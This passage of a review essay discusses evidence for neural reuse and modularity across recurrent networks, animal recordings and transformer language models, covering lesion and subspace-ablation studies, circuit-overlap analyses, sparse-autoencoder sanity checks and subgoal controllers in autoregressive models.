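The delayed-response lesion gives the clearest evidence of reuse. It left the fixed points of the stimulus period almost unchanged, both for pointing to the remembered direction and for pointing the opposite way. But the ring no longer rotated into the output directions when a response was due, so both tasks failed for the same reason. The outputs themselves were not disconnected, because tasks with an immediate response use the same outputs and still worked. The cluster also probably did not hold a separate copy of the mechanism for each task, since the same units varied strongly in both.

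The other rows show that the network's components can fail independently. Comparing stimulus strengths on channel 1 depends on one group of units to take in the stimuli and another to remember them. Lesioning either group impairs this task, but each lesion spares a different set of other tasks.

The failures followed the predicted pattern, but all six lesions were made in one network, and the cutoff between clusters was arbitrary. For both kinds of memory, Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two neighbouring clusters together. They acknowledge that the clusters of units do not match the motifs perfectly.

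### Learning with frozen connections

A network that already has the motifs a new task needs should be able to learn the task without changing its recurrent connections. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except pointing opposite to a remembered stimulus. The networks learned this missing task when the researchers froze all the existing weights and trained only a new rule input, which adds one adjustable number per unit.

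Networks learned with the same speed and accuracy after just two earlier tasks, as long as one contained the opposite-direction motif and the other the memory motif. Networks whose two earlier tasks lacked the opposite-direction motif learned slowly and with variable success, and networks with no earlier training learned much more slowly or failed. A network without the opposite-direction motif could still reuse its old memory ring and form a new fixed point for the missing part of the task.

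Training left the recurrent connections unchanged, so the networks could not have copied an old routine and adjusted the copy. Together with the shared fixed points, this result is good evidence that the networks reused their old machinery for the new task.

On two tasks that required the network to judge whether two stimuli pointed the same way or opposite ways, training only the rule input worked less well than training the whole network. Both tasks have a period unlike any in the other tasks, so the network probably had no suitable motif to reuse.

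### Shared connections or shared computation

*Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes neural reuse as the same neural components supporting several behaviours, citing Candadai and Izquierdo (2018). In a recurrent network, these components could be connections, fixed points, or the path that activity takes between them.

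The network that Claret and colleagues evolved suggests that tasks can share connections without sharing a computation. It had about ten hidden units and performed five logical operations with one set of connections. A separate signal for each task changed the sensitivity of the units, and the activation function could also change. AND and NAND used the same hidden computation, with the output flipped for NAND. XOR used the same connections as AND but different sensitivities and a different activation function, so there is little reason to say that XOR and AND reuse a computation.

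In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, all the tasks use the same recurrent connections, so the fact that two tasks share them is almost no evidence that they reuse a skill. Pointing to a remembered direction and pointing the opposite way also share a ring of fixed points, but the activity reaches it by different paths. Two of the category tasks share fixed points and follow similar paths while the first stimulus is on. Shared fixed points are closer than shared connections to what people usually mean by a reusable skill, because they do the same job in each task and the connections might not.

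### Looking for modules between the units

Saha and colleagues tested directly whether tanh networks contain modules that don't line up with units. They looked for a matrix $Q$ that rewrites the activity $h$ as three blocks of coordinates:

$$Qh=[\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\mathrm{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks should contain what tasks A and B need, and the residual $z_{\mathrm{res}}$ holds everything else. They tried three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

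- A permutation only reorders the units, so each module must be a set of whole units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activity, so a module can be a subspace that includes many units. The subspaces must be at right angles to one another.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and slant the activity, so the subspaces can meet at other angles. Saha and colleagues limited how unevenly it could stretch different directions.

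To see why slanted directions can help, suppose two units have activities $p+q$ and $q$, where $p$ matters for task A and $q$ for task B. If $p$ is 2 and $q$ is 3, the activity is (5, 3). Changing $p$ moves the activity along (1, 0) and changing $q$ moves it along (1, 1), so the two directions are not at right angles. The two quantities can still be separated exactly, because subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's gives $p$, and the second unit's activity is $q$. Setting $q$ to zero gives (2, 0) and leaves $p$ intact, whereas silencing the second unit gives (5, 0), where the first unit's activity still includes $q$.

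The training objective was for a linear readout of $z_A$ to reproduce the correct output for task A, and likewise for B. To ablate subspace A, Saha and colleagues then applied $Q$ at every time step, set $z_A$ to zero, converted the result back to unit activity with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. They measured accuracy on 500 new trials of each task and summarized the results with a double dissociation index:

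$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\big(0,\ \min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task A's subspace, and $c_A$ is the drop on task A after ablating the other task's subspace. The index is high only if ablating each subspace lowers accuracy much more on its own task than on the other.

For example, Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, a task from Mante and others. Average accuracy was 87.2% on each judgement. Ablating the motion subspace reduced motion accuracy to 50.8%, about chance, and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended drops were 0.364 and 0.314 and the unwanted drops were 0.036 and 0.026, so the index calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Separating the subspaces required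 a general invertible matrix, as permutations and rotations gave values near zero.

The main comparison for the networks trained on 11 tasks was between two tasks with nothing in common. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

| Subspaces allowed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
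| At right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any angle, with limited stretching | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of whole units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So the tanh network contains subspaces that the experimenter can damage separately, although looking for specialized units does not find them. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' explanation for the missing clusters.

The scores also depend on how well the search worked. Every rotation is an invertible matrix, so the best invertible solution can't score lower than the best rotation. But in the softplus network, the invertible search reached 0.70 and the rotation 0.73.

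### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible matrix can divide the activity of 256 units in many ways. Saha and colleagues also selected results in ways that favour high scores. During training they kept the version of $Q$ that did best on a measure similar to the index, and 0.47 is the highest value across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. They ran the final tests on new trials, which protects against fitting noise in individual trials but doesn't remove the advantage of choosing the best setting.

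Saha and colleagues ran their most direct controls on the ten networks that judged motion and colour. The learned matrices had an average index of 0.261 in this comparison. For each one, they made 100 random matrices with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations, and these averaged 0.0009. When they shuffled the correct answers and learned new matrices, the average was 0.010. No control matrix had an index as high as the original learned matrix for its network.

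The shuffled answers are the more demanding control, because a random orientation in 256 dimensions is unlikely to line up with any useful direction. Together, the controls show that flexibility and optimization alone do not produce a dissociation. However, Saha and colleagues did not run these controls on the 11-task tanh networks, which produced the 0.47.

Pairs of tasks that share a computation also provide evidence against an artefact. Even with the best settings, the highest index for those pairs was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This also counts against the simpler explanation that the search only separates the signals indicating the current task. If it did, it should have been able to separate all pairs, because every task has its own rule input.

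Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to image and language models, looking for separate subspaces for an image's content and artistic style, or for a sentence's meaning and grammar. They checked which other images or sentences were closest in each subspace, rather than damaging the model and testing its behaviour. In one image model, the nearest neighbours of an image shared its style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. With shuffled labels, the ratio was about one. The method correctly failed to separate the exact content of an image of a digit from the digit's category, because the content already determines the category. These results show that the models encode content and style separately, but not that either subspace is necessary for a particular behaviour.

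### A low score can mean a shared part

The dissociation index would be near one for agent B, which has two copies of its gripper routine, and zero for agent A, which uses a single copy for both tasks. Ablating a shared part reduces accuracy on both tasks, so the intended and unwanted drops are equal.

The pairs of tasks with low scores may therefore be cases of reuse. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli presented together, and the second was to compare the same kind of stimuli with a delay between them. The delayed task needs the same comparison plus memory, so damage to the comparison should impair both tasks, while damage to memory should impair only the delayed one. This pattern would score zero even if the network completely separated comparison from memory. A low score means only that the method found no double dissociation, although Saha and colleagues call these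 pairs nonmodular.

A score of zero does not establish reuse either. It could also mean that the search failed, that the network mixes the computations inseparably, or that the ablation damaged something every task needs. For instance, ablating the residual in the motion and colour networks reduced both accuracies from about 87% to 72%. The residual might contain a shared part, but it also contains most of the network's dimensions, so removing it could disrupt the network in many ways.

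A third task helps tell these possibilities apart. If a subspace performs the comparison, ablating it should impair the immediate and delayed comparisons but spare the task of responding in the opposite direction. Ablating a separate memory subspace should impair only the delayed comparison. Driscoll and colleagues already followed this logic when they lesioned clusters of units in a softplus network. Doing the same in a tanh network would require dividing the activity into more than two functions, which Saha and colleagues leave for future work.

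### What encourages modules to form

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that their networks formed separate motifs because the tasks had separable ingredients, though they think gradient descent may also contribute. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found that separable tasks were not enough to make ordinary feedforward networks modular. In these networks, activity passes through the layers only once. They trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A network could have used four separate channels, but without noise it mixed the inputs and separated them again later.

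Qian and colleagues then added random noise $\eta$ to each unit, with a variance that depended on the unit's activity $h$:

$$\langle\eta^2\rangle\propto|h|^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0$, the noise was the same size for every unit and no modules formed. With $\alpha=1$ (as in some biological neurons) or $\alpha=2$, the networks developed four separate channels. Separation helps because the contributions from irrelevant inputs must cancel out in a mixed network, and noise disturbs the cancellation. Noise of constant size has the same effect as a general penalty on large weights, which is no larger for a mixed network than for a separated one. Noise that grows with activity can favor separation. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but made the functions less accurate.

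To avoid this loss, Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with a penalty on the square of each outgoing weight times the activity of the unit it comes from, raised to the power $\alpha$. The penalty also produced four channels in networks with an activation function similar to softplus, but less clearly with tanh. When the task required mixing two of the inputs, the network mixed them in a single layer and kept everything else separate.

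Even with the penalty, the amount of training data needed to discover modules grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to compare, and the number of regions to cover multiplies with every input. If each input's range is divided into ten parts, four inputs give 10,000 regions and eight give 100 million.

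These modules are separate but not reused, because each of the four functions is different and has its own channel. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would make a network reuse a module, for example by using one adder for two sums. Csordás and colleagues found that their network learned two separate adders. Conditions that favour separation might even discourage sharing.

### Shared subspaces in monkeys

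Some recordings from animals resemble the shared motifs. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three tasks that combined two ways of judging an object with two ways of responding. In one task, the monkeys reported an object's shape by looking towards the upper left or lower right. In another, they reported its colour by looking towards the same two places. In the third, they reported its colour by looking towards the upper right or lower left.

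A classifier trained to read the colour category from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during one colour task also worked in the other colour task, although the eye movements differed. A classifier for eye movements also generalized between the shape task and the colour task that used the same response directions. When a monkey performed that colour task, the shared colour signal appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared response signal. The strength of the colour signal on individual trials predicted the response signal along the correct pair of directions.

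The monkeys received no cue about which task was in effect and had to work it out from rewards. As they discovered that colour now mattered instead of shape, the shared colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%. The shared colour signal was stronger when prefrontal activity before the stimulus indicated the colour task more strongly. The monkeys' brains seem to select an existing colour judgement and connect it to the appropriate response.

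Classifiers generalized less well between the two tasks in three other brain regions, including a visual area, and not significantly in the striatum, although colour information was present there. The shared code therefore seems to depend on how a region represents the colour, and not simply on the same colours entering the eye in both tasks.

Tafazoli and colleagues recorded the shared subspaces but did not disturb them, so the evidence is still correlational. Activity can predict a signal without being necessary for the task. In the networks that judged motion and colour, Saha and colleagues found single directions in the activity that predicted the strength of the motion or colour signal with an $R^2$ of about 0.77, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. To establish reuse in monkeys, researchers would have to show that disrupting the shared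 colour subspace impairs both colour tasks and leaves the shape task mostly intact.

### One memory system for tones and choices

A part can also do the same job twice within one task. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice to compare two tones separated by a one-second delay. After another one-second delay, the mice had to lick a spout if the tones matched and refrain if they differed. The mice had to remember the first tone during the first delay and could remember their decision during the second.

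In the medial prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode the first tone during the first delay could also decode the upcoming choice during the second, and vice versa. Osako and colleagues conclude that the same subspace maintains memories regardless of their content. Mice performed better when the two memory codes were more closely aligned. The recorded neurons also formed clusters, including one that contributed mainly while the tones played and another that contributed mainly during the delays.

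The alignment may have a simpler explanation in how the mice were trained. In the shared code, the low tone corresponded to licking and the high tone to not licking. In early training the first tone was always low, and a low second tone meant that the mouse should lick. Osako and colleagues suspect that this history linked low tones with reward. The shared signal might partly reflect an expectation of reward or a tendency to lick, as well as a general memory. However, they found that licking movements themselves could not explain it.

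In living mice, Osako and colleagues used light to suppress the main excitatory neurons across the prefrontal or parietal area, which impaired performance at nearly every stage of the task. This shows that the areas are necessary, but not that one group of neurons stores both memories. They silenced individual clusters only in recurrent networks trained to reproduce the mice's behaviour and neural activity. Silencing the memory cluster late in either delay impaired the network, but silencing it during the tones did not.

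We would expect this pattern from reuse, but a model can reproduce recordings without working like the brain. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, warn that even near-perfect reconstruction of neural activity does not guarantee the right dynamics. The model may contain features that the real system lacks, or use external inputs to produce changes that the circuit generated itself.

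Osako and colleagues propose testing their account in mice, using patterned light to target chosen neurons at chosen moments. If they are right, silencing the memory neurons during the first delay should impair the comparison of the tones, and silencing them during the second delay should impair the report of the decision. Silencing them while the tones play should do little harm.

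## Shared circuits in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can do far more tasks than the recurrent networks trained by Driscoll and colleagues, so they have more opportunities to reuse parts. Researchers look for reuse by comparing circuits, which are small sets of components that interventions have shown to carry out a given behaviour. They find the circuit for each of two tasks and check whether the circuits share components.

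### How researchers find a circuit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position in the text it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. Ignoring some rescaling, the final list is

$$x_{\text{final}}=x_0+\sum_i v_i+\sum_j w_j$$

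where $v_i$ is the output of attention head $i$ and $w_j$ is the output of feedforward layer $j$. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each position so far a weight, called its attention, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. A feedforward layer processes each position separately. At the end, the model turns the list at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

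Activation patching tests what a component contributes to a model's output. For example, the text "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". If the second sentence starts with "Anna" instead, the continuation should be "Tom". An experimenter runs the model on both versions, then reruns the second version with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the first. If this shifts the prediction towards "Anna", that head's output matters for the choice of name.

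An attention head may affect the prediction directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by holding the other components at their original values, except those whose response the experimenter wants to measure. Researchers usually start with the heads that directly affect the prediction, then work backwards to the heads that influence those.

### Two tasks and one copying process

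The first detailed test of reuse with these methods came from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. One task was to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, known as indirect object identification. Wang and others had already found the circuit for this task in a smaller model, and Merullo and colleagues found the same steps in theirs:

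1. Some heads detect that a name, Tom, appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads add a signal that steers later heads away from that name.
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, Anna, and raise its score as the next word.

In the other task, the prompt described three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. The model again detected a repeated word (here the object in the question), and mover heads again copied the answer. In place of the inhibition heads, "content gatherer" heads passed the mover heads information about which object the question named. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

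The two circuits contained 32 heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). The other seven were three inhibition heads, three content gatherers and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to.

GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although its answer was always one of the three in the question. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, as they attend to the repeated name in the other task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

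The experimenters had to know the right answer to do this, so the rise doesn't mean that the model could have solved the task unaided. Part of the rise is also unsurprising, because making the negative mover attend to wrong answers lowers their scores whatever the rest of the circuit does. This change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence of a shared process. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The mover heads therefore responded to inhibition as expected from the circuit for names, even though the model doesn't normally use inhibition effectively for colours.

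### Overlap needs a baseline

GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads. Two random sets as large as these circuits would share about two heads, so chance can't explain an overlap of 25. But some heads are useful for almost any task. Any task that requires copying a word from the prompt will probably use mover heads, so two circuits could overlap heavily without sharing anything more specific.

Merullo and colleagues therefore looked at two more tasks, completing a year so that a war ends after it starts and naming a country's capital. The circuit for years had 18 components, of which four were also in the circuit for colours and three in the circuit for names. The circuit for capitals had 16 components and shared four with each. Counted the same way as the 78%, as a share of all the components in either circuit, the overlaps are only about 7–10%.

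So not every pair of tasks has such high overlap. But four of the seven main heads that produced the capital were mover heads from the earlier circuits, even though the capital's name was not in the prompt. The shared part seems to be a general operation for extracting and copying information. This counts as reuse, but it is weak evidence that a model has reusable modules for more specialized skills.

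The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although four of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads in both tasks. A larger model has room for many heads that do similar work, so it may rely on different ones for different tasks, a little like agent B with its two gripper routines. The evidence from the larger models is preliminary because it covers only the last step of each circuit.

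### Earlier tests with weight masks

Weight masks, which keep only the weights that a chosen task needs, had given less encouraging results. Csordás and colleagues, who found networks that learned addition twice, also tested a transformer and an LSTM on translating commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained the networks on all kinds of command, then learned a mask on a restricted set, which might include "jump" alone and "walk twice" but not "jump twice".

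In both networks, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply when only the weights needed for the restricted set were kept. A single routine for "twice" should have handled those combinations too, so Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations. The result might overstate the separation, because the mask removes every weight not needed for the restricted commands, including any part of a shared routine that is needed only for the missing combinations.

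They found little sharing in a simpler setting too. They trained a feedforward network to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The network mostly used new weights for each task until it ran out of spare ones, although it could have relearned only its first layer to undo the shuffle and reused the rest.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used a similar method and got more favourable results. In one task, a network saw four images of two shapes and had to find the one that broke a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touching it". The researchers learned a mask for each half of the rule, then deleted the weights each mask selected. In many networks, this damaged the ability to judge "inside" much more than "touching", or the reverse. They also found separable parts in a small transformer that checked grammar, more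 consistently when it had been pretrained on other text.

Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on networks with random weights. It could still find a set of weights that performed one half of the rule, so masks are flexible enough that they can give misleading results. Deleting those weights selectively damaged that half in many trained networks, but not in the random ones. For three of the subroutines they tested in image networks, though, the trained and random networks did not differ significantly.

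They argue that Csordás and colleagues had not searched for a general "repeat" operation and could have missed one. This criticism is fair, but their own experiment doesn't show reuse either. They trained a separate network for each rule, so they could not test whether a single "inside" detector served both "inside and touching" and "inside and a certain number". The results show that one task can have separable parts. These studies used small networks and are now mainly useful for showing what can go wrong with the method.

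### Arithmetic in digits and words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, returned to the question of whether a network learns the same operation twice, using 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models solved 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. A model with one adder should use the same units for "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two", whereas a model with a separate adder for words should not.

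Patching every unit in a large model would take too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching. They compared each problem $x$ with a version $x'$ in which plus and minus were swapped, and gave unit $i$ the score

$$\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activity, and $M$ measures how strongly the model favors its own answer to $x$ over its own answer to $x'$. For example, if a unit's activity is 3 for the addition and 1 for the subtraction, and raising its activity by 1 raises $M$ by 0.05, its score is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. The circuit for each format consisted of the top-scoring 1% of feedforward units.

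| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of each circuit is shared. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

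The results for individual problems are more informative. The model almost always got a problem in words wrong when the units from the digit circuit contributed little to it, and was more likely to get it right, though still far from certain to, when they contributed more. To check that this did not come from the approximation, de Varda and colleagues replaced the activity of the digit circuit directly. The model was more likely to have solved the problems on which this replacement had a larger effect. The relationship was much weaker for random units from the same layers.

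This is good evidence against a separate adder for words, because such an adder would have produced many correct answers without the digit circuit. The result also differs from that of Csordás and colleagues, possibly because a large model trained on varied text benefits more from representing "44" and "forty-four" alike.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap doesn't show what the shared units compute. They scored the units only at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so some may help to produce a number rather than calculate it. The comparison with random units does not rule this out. A better baseline would be a circuit for a task that ends in a number but involves no arithmetic, such as repeating a number from the prompt.

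The model's uncertainty about the next token is a simpler way to predict errors than the digit circuit. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted correct answers about as well as the circuit did for English, and better for Spanish and Italian. The circuit still added some information in all three languages.

### Weighing symbols and weighing reports

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested transfer more directly by choosing heads on one task and removing them in another. The first task had no right answer. Its prompts contained long runs of the letters B and C, and the researchers measured how the balance between the letters changed the model's preference between two answer words. They searched for small sets of heads where silencing the heads removed this effect, and replacing their output with the average from prompts with the opposite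 balance reproduced it.

In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, silencing one to 12 heads removed 66–92% of the effect, depending on how the letters were arranged. The researchers then gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. The model was right 77% of the time, and it couldn't succeed just by counting words because each state's name appeared equally often.

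| Eight heads silenced | Fall in accuracy on the reports |
|---|---|
| Chosen on the reports task itself | 15.2 points |
| Chosen on letters, with yes and no as answers | 8.2 points |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

Heads chosen without any reports therefore had about half the effect of heads chosen for the task. In a second set of experiments, the heads chosen on letters lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points in three models, the largest of which had a billion parameters.

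Both tasks asked for "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might weigh evidence or might only help choose between those words. Li and colleagues say their results can't distinguish these explanations. Other results suggest that the answer words matter a good deal. Heads chosen with "various" and "successful" as the answers removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". In a wider scan of answer words and letter arrangements, a fixed set of heads passed strict thresholds for both tests in only 6% of cases.

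One way to settle this would be to silence the same eight heads while the model answers yes-or-no questions that don't require weighing evidence, such as whether a word appears in a list. If accuracy fell just as much, the heads would probably be involved in answering yes-or-no questions generally. If accuracy stayed the same, shared processing of evidence would be more likely.

### Sparse autoencoders as synergy extraction

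Comparing heads or units can miss a module spread across many of them, like the subspaces in tanh networks. Sparse autoencoders look for patterns in a model's joint activity instead. They are the closest transformer counterpart to extracting synergies from EMG.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual form. An encoder turns the activity $x$ into a list of mostly zero values $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from it:

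$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the patterns, usually called features, and $z$ says how strongly each is active. They play the same roles as the synergies and their commands. Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second is the sum of the values in $z$, which are never negative, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A variant called TopK instead keeps only the $k$ largest values.

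Unlike synergy extraction, a sparse autoencoder uses many more patterns, called features, than there are numbers in the activity, but only a few at a time. In one of the models that Korznikov and colleagues studied, the activity had 2,304 numbers and the autoencoder had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at once. Autoencoders use so many features because, under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. Researchers have found features that respond to DNA sequences or legal language, for example.

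Non-unique solutions are still a problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't separate them, just as it can't separate two muscle groups that are always active.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activity well while recovering few of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three recovered almost none.

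### Interpretable features in random networks

A transformer with random weights is a good null model because it has learned no skills. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of when each autoencoder feature was active, then used it to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the feature. Features scored as more interpretable when these judgments were more accurate.

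Scores were often similar for trained and random transformers, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced the code for each word with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. So the interpretable features in random networks seem to depend on regularities in the text, which the random weights mostly preserve. The cadaver finger experiment raised the same problem for muscle synergies.

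The features differed, though. In random networks they tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while in trained networks features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the interpretability score, and that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models. They also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers and chess-playing models in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones.

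Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values or kept them close to their random starting points, then compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether changing a feature could make a targeted edit to the model.

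One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because it let each feature's direction move as long as its similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to the starting direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, which leaves considerable room for learning. The comparison is still a problem for the tests, which should give much higher scores to an autoencoder free to find the best directions.

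### Do different runs agree?

If an autoencoder finds a model's true features, retraining it from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders agreed less between runs than the older kind that penalizes $z$, even though TopK recovered the most features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. So agreement between runs does not reliably show which method finds the true features.

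If a model represents a million concepts and each autoencoder has room for 131,000, two runs could find different features that are all real. But they could also divide the same activity in different ways, as in the example with four muscles. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. Peng and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), also defend sparse autoencoders, but recommend using them to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones.

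These are reasonable defences of the tool, but accepting them means giving up the claim that matters most for reuse. Suppose a feature is active both when a model adds numbers and when it compares dates. Another run of the autoencoder might produce two features instead, one for each task, and the apparent reuse would disappear. The feature is still a useful lead, which researchers could test by removing its direction from the model's activity. Repeating the test with the closest features from several other runs would show whether the result depends on how one autoencoder happened to divide the activity.

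## Recombining learned pieces in new tasks

A circuit that serves two familiar tasks may still depend on the order of events during training. A more demanding test is to use the circuit in a sequence or combination that the network never practised. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a cup and then open a drawer, and also to press a button and then fetch a cup. If it stored each sequence as a single routine, it has no routine for opening the drawer and then pressing the button. If it stored a separate routine for each step, it can perform the new sequence, provided that each routine works from wherever the previous one left the arm.

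An agent can pass this test even if its original tasks don't share a routine. Agent B, for example, could use either copy of its gripper routine in a third task, which would show that the copy isn't tied to its original task but not that the first two tasks share it. Failing the test doesn't show that the parts can't be reused, because the network may only lack a way to select them. For example, the recurrent networks that learned a new task from old dynamical motifs first needed training on a new rule input.

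### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested recombination in networks trained on recordings of other agents. In one environment, an agent had to visit coloured squares in a set order on a grid of 49 squares. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant did the same by controlling eight joints. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or goals. A network learned to predict the next action and, to some extent, the next observation.

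The grid had eight colours, numbered 0 to 7, and four subgoals, each to visit a particular pair of colours. Every training task joined three of these pairs, such as 0-1, 4-5, 2-3. The test task was twice as long: 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3. None of its five transitions from one pair to the next occurred in any of the 16 training tasks, so a network that had memorized which pair follows which would go wrong at every transition. The ant's test was shorter, but none of its transitions had appeared in training either.

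The researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the current subgoal from a network's activity. In the grid network, the probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy isn't possible because the first steps towards one colour are often the same as those towards another. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent's path made that subgoal clearer.

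To find out whether they could also set the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and inserted a controller between two layers:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Here $e$ is the network's activity at that point and $U$ is a matrix. They trained one matrix per subgoal, using labelled recordings of the training tasks. In the grid each matrix had rank 16, so it could change the activity in at most 16 independent directions out of 256. They then switched the controllers on in the order the new task required. The success rate was high in both environments, with no further training of the network.

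The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoal up to the end. By the last layers, the network has probably begun to turn the subgoal into a particular action, so changing the subgoal there comes too late.

### Finding controllers without labels

Someone had to label every subgoal to train these controllers and choose when to switch them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a second network, the metacontroller, to discover both the controllers and the switching times. At each time step it works as follows:

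1. An encoder proposes a code of eight numbers, $\tilde z_t$.
2. A switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the proposal replaces the current code: $z_t=\beta_t\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$.
3. A decoder turns the code into a controller matrix and inserts it halfway through the frozen network.

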